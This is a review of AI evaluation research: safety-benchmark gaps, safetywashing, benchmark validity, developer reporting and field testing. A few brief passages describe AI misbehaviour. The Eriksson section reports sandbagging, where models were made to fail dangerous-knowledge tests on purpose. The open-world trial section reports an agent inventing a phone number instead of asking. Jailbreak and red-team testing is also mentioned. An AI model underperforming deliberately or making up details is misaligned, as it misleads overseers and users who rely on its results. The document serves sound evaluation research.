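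Shevlane and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is a good reason to investigate, but the survey measured what researchers considered plausible rather than how often such events happen.

The evidence for everyday harms has a different weakness. Researchers can easily show that a model produces stereotypes, but they often can't measure how much those stereotypes harm people. So neither side had the figures to show that focusing on its priority would prevent more harm.

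The priorities also overlap. Persuasion is on the list of nine dangerous abilities, and Weidinger and colleagues would also measure it in ordinary users. They pointed out that research on ethical harms and on extreme risks had developed in separate communities, and hoped the three layers would give both a common framework. A single experiment on whether a chatbot changes people's political views could serve both, though the first group would worry about individual voters being misinformed and the second about manipulation of the electorate as a whole.

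### What the existing evaluations covered

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, examined the harms that researchers were testing for. They searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' technical documents for safety evaluations from January 2018 to mid-December 2023. They counted only evaluations that had been applied to a generative AI system, and found more than 200.

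One of the three gaps they describe is the modality gap, which concerns the type of output. Nearly all the evaluations covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video, although AI systems could already produce convincing voices and music. An evaluator can transcribe speech and run a text test on it, but the transcript loses sarcasm and does not show that the voice imitates a real person.

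The risk coverage gap is that evaluations covered some types of harm far more than others. Ninety-five evaluations dealt with toxic content or how a model represents groups of people, while far fewer dealt with malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or economic and environmental harm. Even these 95 were narrow, since 21 measured bias through associations between gender and occupation, and six of those measured nothing else.

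This narrow focus goes back to two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, which researchers created to check whether gender stereotypes about jobs affect how a program interprets pronouns. Developers later used the datasets to test for social bias in general, and others copied the approach for image generators. Religion, disability and social class received much less attention.

The context gap is the uneven spread of evaluations across the three layers. Most of the evaluations tested a model's output in isolation, and few studied people using a system or effects on society. Studies of use or societal effects were more common for harms to autonomy, the economy and the environment.

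Rauh and colleagues included most of the people who had proposed the layers, so they were looking for gaps that their own framework predicted. They also searched only for English publications, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. These limitations do not make it likely that they missed many video evaluations. But the counts are better evidence of where tests were missing than of where there were enough, because ten weak tests of the same stereotype count as ten evaluations.

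The review supports the complaint that evaluators neglected users and society. It also supports the claim by Shevlane and colleagues that few evaluations targeted severe misuse.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark described as measuring safety can measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether generally more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit.

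They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on it as that model's capability score.

They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and none of the $n$ models tie, the correlation is

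$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
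|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
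| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company can raise these scores by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They give the example of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. Others contain enough information to answer correctly, and scores on these had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included the unambiguous questions only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a measure of safety.

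The choice of metric can have the same effect. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is an average squared error, so lower is better. For a model that states confidence $c$ and is then right with probability $p_c$, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09, against 0.24) because it is right more often. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

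The negative correlations matter as much as the positive ones. More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions but contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A safety score that averaged both measures could stay the same even if each changed a lot.

The correlations depend on which models are in the sample. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size, and over such a range, differences in general ability are likely to hide other differences. Among equally capable models, TruthfulQA might still detect differences in how carefully they answer. The sample also includes no models released after 2024.

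An improvement on a highly correlated benchmark can still be useful. If a larger model stops repeating a medical myth, its users benefit, even if the developer did no safety research to achieve it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero. The study compares benchmarks with one another, so it can't show which of them predict harm to people.

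### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) questioned whether examining a model can establish that it is safe. They focus mainly on misuse, and their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may tell someone that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be certain of refusing phishing emails, the model would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones.

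They make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about ordinary biology, and much of the difficulty lies in getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They praise an OpenAI study for comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. But the study measured only how well participants found information, so it did not show whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory and equipment.

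Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as in email scanners. They want evaluators to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds one it can't prevent would have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

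Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with much of this but objecting to the blanket conclusion. Cullen argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that someone has to work out which is best in each case.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally said the same about sexual images of adults who have not consented, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether someone has consented. They added that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

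That correction strengthens Cullen's case. A model can prevent some misuse without knowing the context, if the harmless requests it refuses have little value. Whether to rely on the model then depends partly on how much is lost through those refusals. Evaluators can study this by counting wrongly refused requests as well as harmful answers.

The argument doesn't rule out dangerous-capability evaluations, since what a model can do depends on the model and its tools, even if the resulting harm depends on much else. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, so that others can prepare. They reject treating a test result as proof that a model is safe.

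People from several of these camps have since contributed to the same report. Contributors to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include Narayanan, Kapoor and Usman Gohar, who worked on the list of social impacts. Yoshua Bengio had co-written the case for testing dangerous abilities. The contributors may still disagree about which harms should come first, and governments that test models before release now have to make that choice too.

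## 2025 and 2026: what reviews of existing evaluations found

Rauh and colleagues had surveyed more than 200 safety evaluations to find out which harms they covered. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers did similar but larger surveys of capability benchmarks and the reports that developers publish with new models.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The search began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remainder and made the final selection. For each paper, the experts recorded what the benchmark's creators said they were measuring, which tasks they chose, how they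 scored the answers and what they concluded.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reused material from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference answer | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
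| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

More than a fifth of the papers gave no definition. Of the definitions the experts found, 47.8% were contested, often because people use words such as "harmlessness" in several senses.

The shortage of statistics matters most when scores are close. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that scores 87% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a rival that scores 88% may be no better. Reused material causes a different problem. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers.

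Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, to show how they would judge a benchmark. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics because its creators described what they were testing, wrote the problems from scratch and reported how much results varied between runs. But a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to answer, and GSM8K doesn't measure these separately. Models also do much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw the old ones in training. GSM8K's validity is more doubtful when someone cites a score as evidence of general logical reasoning.

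The percentages are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high enough to establish that few creators used statistics, but too low to give much weight to differences of a few percentage points. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This is a serious gap because, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art.

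Most of the review concerns flaws in the benchmarks themselves. Bean and colleagues also ask creators to justify a benchmark by its real-world applications, but a test of school mathematics could meet that standard without measuring how the model affects schoolchildren.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the faults of benchmarks. More than half of the studies date from 2023 or later. The paper sorts their criticisms into nine groups, which range from poor records of how people made a dataset to the commercial pressure to win.

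One model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs accurately in X-ray images was picking up the chest drains that doctors had already inserted to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Another team found that only 9 of 30 language models came with a report on whether test questions had appeared in the training data. Developers can also make a model do badly on purpose, for example to avoid safety regulation, which is known as "sandbagging". Researchers got leading models to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on tests of harmless knowledge.

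Those faults all concern how benchmarks measure, but Eriksson and colleagues also describe a study that found fault with what they measure. Its researchers compared the tasks doctors wanted AI to help with against existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not match the doctors' needs, and none covered the most urgently requested tasks.

Eriksson and colleagues wanted to map the range of complaints, so they started from well-known critiques and followed the citations. Bean and colleagues' counts are better evidence of how common each fault is, because a collection of critical papers can't show that.

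### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, turned from the tests to what developers publish about them. They collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They then scored the reporting on Solaiman and colleagues' seven categories for a base system:

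- 0 if the report contained nothing on the subject
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a remark that the model can show bias
- 2 for a concrete result with too little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to give credit for details such as the hardware used.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Third parties had also published almost nothing on this, because they would need developers to tell them how many people did the work, where and on what terms.

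The gap between the two averages probably overstates the difference. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party work by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper on bias was therefore included because it evaluated bias, while a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. But this doesn't explain why developers scored so low on a scale where one concrete result earns a 2.

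The study gives average scores for release reports by quarter. Combining the quarters, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly averages:

| Category | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January to September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Disparate performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
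| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. Part of the decline could come from new developers who never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave a good account of its bias tests for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Reporting on bias did recover to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

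To find out why, the researchers held interviews in September 2025 with ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies don't report on it because they don't want to look bad. Another said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and blamed the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got more attention because customers worry about their own reputations. Others cited practical obstacles, such as shortages of staff and good methods.

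Ten anonymous people, recruited mostly in Europe and North America, can't represent the whole industry, but their explanation fits the figures on environmental reporting. Developers knew how to report energy use in 2022, so a lack of methods can't account for the decline. A lack of methods is a more plausible excuse for privacy and labour, where reporting was never good.

Reuel and colleagues stress that they scored how detailed the reporting was, not how sound the evaluations were. A bias test described in full could score 3 and one mentioned in passing would score 1, regardless of how good the test was. They also left out tests for severe misuse, such as biosecurity evaluations, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer ignores every kind of harm. A perfect score wouldn't mean that anyone had studied the model's effects on people, because the seven categories cover the model before anyone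 has chosen a use for it.

### From a contested concept to a number

If so many benchmark creators don't clearly define what they measure, the obvious reform is to require them to. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that social scientists have long had a procedure for this, since they measure disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias. The paper adapts Adcock and Collier's four-level framework from 2001, using text that demeans social groups as its main example.

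1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the term. Here it takes in every social group and every idea of what it is to demean one.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit version of it. The evaluators might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. From research in psychology and linguistics, they might then list the patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They also decide how the patterns add up to a measurement.
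3. The measurement instrument is the procedure for finding those patterns. The evaluators might hire linguists, members of the groups or crowd workers to mark them, and would have to write instructions, train the markers and run a trial.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out when the evaluators apply the instrument to a sample of the system's output.

If $c_j(o)$ is the number of times that pattern $j$ occurs in output $o$, the measurement in this example is a simple sum:

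$$D(o) = \sum_j c_j(o)$$

An output that compares women to animals twice and describes disability as a disease once would score 3. The formula treats the two kinds of description as equally bad, which someone might reasonably object to. The framework's advantage is that it makes this objection easy to raise, because a disability organisation can argue about the second level without understanding the software used at the third.

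Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers usually jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, gave only a broad definition of a stereotype and relied on crowd workers for examples. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype, and they may have decided differently from one another.

Nobody has an answer key for a concept like this, so the framework also includes seven ways to check the result.

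| Check | What it could involve for demeaning text |
|---|---|
| Face validity | A colleague looks at the method and notices that the patterns leave out slurs |
| Content validity | People with disabilities point out that the list should include calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent validity | The counts should agree with those from a program trained to find the same patterns |
| Discriminant validity | The counts should differ from a measure of text that is merely hostile |
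| Hypothesis validity | The counts should confirm what evaluators already know, for example that users often complain about demeaning text |
| Predictive validity | The counts should help to predict whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential validity | A company that blocks high-scoring text might also block advice to a disabled person about their own life |

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure takes time and that it will be hard to get researchers to adopt it. They argue that any real improvement would take a lot of work, and that researchers who already think about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down.

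The reform that Wallach and colleagues propose changes how evaluators measure but doesn't specify what they should measure. An evaluator could use the four levels to measure whether users feel harmed, which the paper gives as an example of an impact. But in its demeaning-text example, the evaluator only counts phrases in a system's output.

### A better record of each score

*Evaluation Cards* is about what readers can find out about a published score. Reuel and many of the same colleagues built a website that gathers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It shows exactly which test each score comes from. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on MATH comes from a version called MATH-500. The site also shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how well its creators documented it, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

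For 96.5% of the measurements, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. The usual gaps were the limit on the length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. The site draws on other databases and leaderboards, so it might count a setting as missing if a developer gave it only in the text of a long report, but this doesn't affect the finding that organisations' results disagreed.

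The cards reform how benchmarks are reported. They can include a benchmark's purpose and intended users, which could help a hospital see that a popular medical benchmark was not designed for the decision it has to make. The hospital would still have to find or create a better test.

### When the best models tie

A benchmark can also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest level anyone has observed and their scores are too similar to tell them apart. They examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

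$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, which measures how far apart the two scores might be by chance. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small relative to SE, and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. $S$ was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the researchers classify as high or very high saturation.

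That count depends heavily on how they estimated the noise. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would have dominated the results, so the researchers used the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 10,000 questions. The formula treats these as 100 questions, and the index is 0.70. With all 10,000, the same gap would be about six standard errors and the index practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full numbers, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

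Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks did this. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was weak. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, because if every leading model scores nearly perfectly on a valid test, the models can do the task.

Test builders have responded by looking for harder tasks. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the old design as text-only problems that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve in several hours. Epoch considers this design obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features. In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, its staff discuss a benchmark made of real mathematical problems that nobody has solved. These tests can again distinguish between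 strong models, but they still measure capability.

### One long task in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose a bigger change of method. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an AI agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and study closely what it does. They may step in if the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a test to prove it is human. Researchers can't do this for the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark, so benchmarks may underestimate what an agent can do. Benchmarks can also overestimate it, because an agent can be trained for any task precise enough to grade automatically.

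As a first trial, the researchers asked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review, than in the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

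People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The records also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed this, as well as the fact that the app's sound switch did nothing.

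Kapoor and colleagues accept that one run isn't enough to rank models or estimate how often an agent would succeed. They recommend open-world evaluations as a supplement to benchmarks, mainly to give early warning. They told Apple about their own results four weeks before publishing them, because spammers could use agents to flood the App Store with apps.

That warning is about a possible harm, but the evaluation was still meant to find out what an agent can do. Whether spam apps would get past Apple's reviewers and cheat customers depends on Apple, the spammers and the customers. An open-world evaluation could at least reveal behaviour nobody had thought to test for, such as the invented phone number.

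### Hardt's defence of rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt lists the critics' charges, including narrow research, gamed scores, biased data and the exploitation of the people who label it, and writes, "All of this is true." But he thinks the critics don't explain why the field still made enormous progress. Statisticians advise locking test data away, because people who keep reusing the same test will end up with methods that suit only that test. Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years, so by that reasoning their methods should have failed elsewhere.

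Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data better than scores do. A model that gets 80% on one set of photographs may get far less on another, even a similar one. But if model A beats model B on the first set, it usually beats B on the second as well. *ImageNot* (2024), a study he co-wrote, tested this on a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible, built from noisy web material. The researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

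A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that a share $\eta$ of the answers in the key are wrong at random. A model that is truly right with probability $a$ will match the key with probability

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)a.$$

If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that should score 90% gets 82%, and one that should score 80% gets 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher, as it will whenever less than half of the key is wrong. Harder photographs can also lower every model's score without changing the order. The ranking becomes unreliable if the errors favour one model over another.

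Reliable rankings also help explain the progress. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny, blurry pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. No company needs software to classify them, but models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers could therefore test many ideas on the smaller dataset with little computing power, and use much more only on the best ones. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. A researcher choosing which of two methods to develop further needs a correct ranking but not a meaningful score. The same reasoning supports Lawrence's comparison of benchmarks with engine tests.

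This is a strong defence of benchmarks for research, but a weaker one for practical use, as Fang and colleagues' tests of ImageNet models showed. Rankings can also differ between groups of people. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's product had the lowest error rate overall, but Face++ made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men.

Hardt himself thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models. One reason is that the models were trained on different parts of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because its training material was closer to the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material just before testing it.

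Rankings that combine many tasks can also change when weak models are added. Hardt writes that such additions can change the order at the top of popular benchmarks, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average rank on three tasks. Model A comes first on two and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter, which trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that task, which raises its average to 2.00 and puts B in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

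He also worries that evaluators will run out of ways to mark models' answers as the models overtake them. Models can mark one another's work, but they favour their own. Statistical corrections help, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable. In his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he tries to supply the theory they have lacked.

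### What a ranking leaves unanswered about harm

Even if Hardt's repairs succeed, a ranking only puts models in order. One model ranks first whether all of them are too dangerous to release or all are safe enough. A regulator who wants to allow a medical chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 conversations needs a rate, and by Hardt's own account, numbers of this kind don't carry over from one dataset to another.

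Ren and colleagues found that some safety scores fall as capability rises, so a model that ranks higher on capability is not necessarily less harmful.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, explain why success with capability benchmarks may not carry over to safety. Evaluators can check whether a model has translated a sentence or recognised a dog correctly, but people have to agree on criteria before anyone can judge whether it is safe or aligned with human values. In their view, benchmark scores tracked real progress in capability, but nobody has shown that they do so for safety or alignment. Some parts of safety are easier to check than they suggest, such as whether a patient took a harmful dose, though a question-and-answer benchmark can't check this because it involves no patients.

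The question has become more pressing as models solve the hardest capability tests. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"

That score is strong evidence that the model can do advanced mathematics. But a school deciding whether to give the model to its pupils already knows that it can do their homework. The school needs to know whether pupils will learn more or less mathematics with it, which requires testing the pupils.

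## 2025 and 2026: measuring what happens to people

Schwartz and colleagues argue in "Reality Check" that evaluators need field tests to find out how AI affects the people who use it. In these tests, people use an AI system under fairly realistic conditions while researchers record how they use it and what they do as a result.

A study might involve hundreds or even thousands of people. Participants should use the system repeatedly over days or weeks, because people change how they use a tool as they get used to it. To avoid bias, researchers should randomly assign participants to conditions and hide which condition each person is in. Researchers also have to follow the ethical rules for research on human subjects. Benchmarks are appealing in large part because they don't have these requirements.

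Schwartz and colleagues propose combining field tests with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming might show that a chatbot will reveal a stranger's address to a devious user. A field test could then show how often this happens in ordinary use, if at all. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal how AI affects democracy or employment.

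### NIST's pilot

Reva Schwartz had already helped to design a programme like this, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the US agency that had measured false matches in face recognition. In its plan for a pilot, it proposed to study models and people as one system. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

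The applications did everyday tasks that stood in for more serious risks. A TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, to represent keeping personal or dangerous information secret. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, to represent problems with personalisation, such as bias. A travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. This made the tests safe for the public, but an application that avoids spoilers won't necessarily protect medical records.

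The materials that NIST (2025) published show how the three levels of testing worked:

1. In model testing, NIST gave each application a fixed set of prompts. For example, it asked the meal planner how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease.
2. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.
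3. In field testing, people used the applications for the intended purpose, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

None of the levels covers effects on institutions or the economy, which Weidinger and colleagues had put in the top layer of their framework.

Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations. NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers in what it calls a measurement tree, where each score summarises the scores below it. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. In field testing, the travel planner scored 3.06 on the annotators' labels and 1.67 on the testers' answers, which average 2.36. In the three examples that NIST published, an application's overall score is the highest of the scores for its three levels.

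| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different tasks. But results for the same application also differed between levels of testing. The meal planner looked riskiest when NIST used its fixed prompts, while the TV guide looked riskiest when ordinary people used it. An evaluator who ran only the fixed prompts would have missed this difference.

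The difference may not mean much, since the meal planner had only eight fixed prompts and the TV guide three. The field-testing scores also include users' opinions, which the model-testing scores do not. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, who developed the trees at NIST, write in *Branching Out* (2025) that the trees still lack good methods for capturing uncertainty and are therefore better for describing AI models than for comparing them.

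Even these simple rules were hard to apply. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times. People would probably find it even harder to agree on whether a conversation had made someone too dependent on a chatbot.

The questionnaire covered whether people trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal it had recommended, but not whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill. The pilot therefore measured people's perceptions and intentions, which a benchmark doesn't, but it didn't measure consequences.

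ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research reports in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so no product passes or fails it. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. It also continues conventional testing through a programme launched in July 2026, which tests models on hidden data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

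### Medical advice with and without people

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led an experiment on how much a model's medical knowledge helps the public (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms. The 1,298 participants had to say what the condition might be and what the person should do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

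The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. People in the control group could use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
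| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Some users left out important symptoms. The chatbots often mentioned several possible conditions, and users didn't reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

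A medical benchmark measures something like the first row of the table. A better-informed model could raise that row's score for naming the condition by only about five percentage points, while people using the models scored about 60 points below it. To close that gap, a chatbot would have to ask better questions and give advice that people can follow, and exam scores don't measure either ability.

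The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more accurately, or might panic and leave out more. The experiment measured people's decisions, so it doesn't show whether anyone's health would have suffered. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at getting people to supply missing details, but researchers would need a new group of participants to check.

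The researchers also tried a cheaper method, in which a language model played the patient, but the results did not predict how the human participants would do. This is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that relies on simulated users.

### Two measures of breast cancer screening

Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk, and one read each of the rest.

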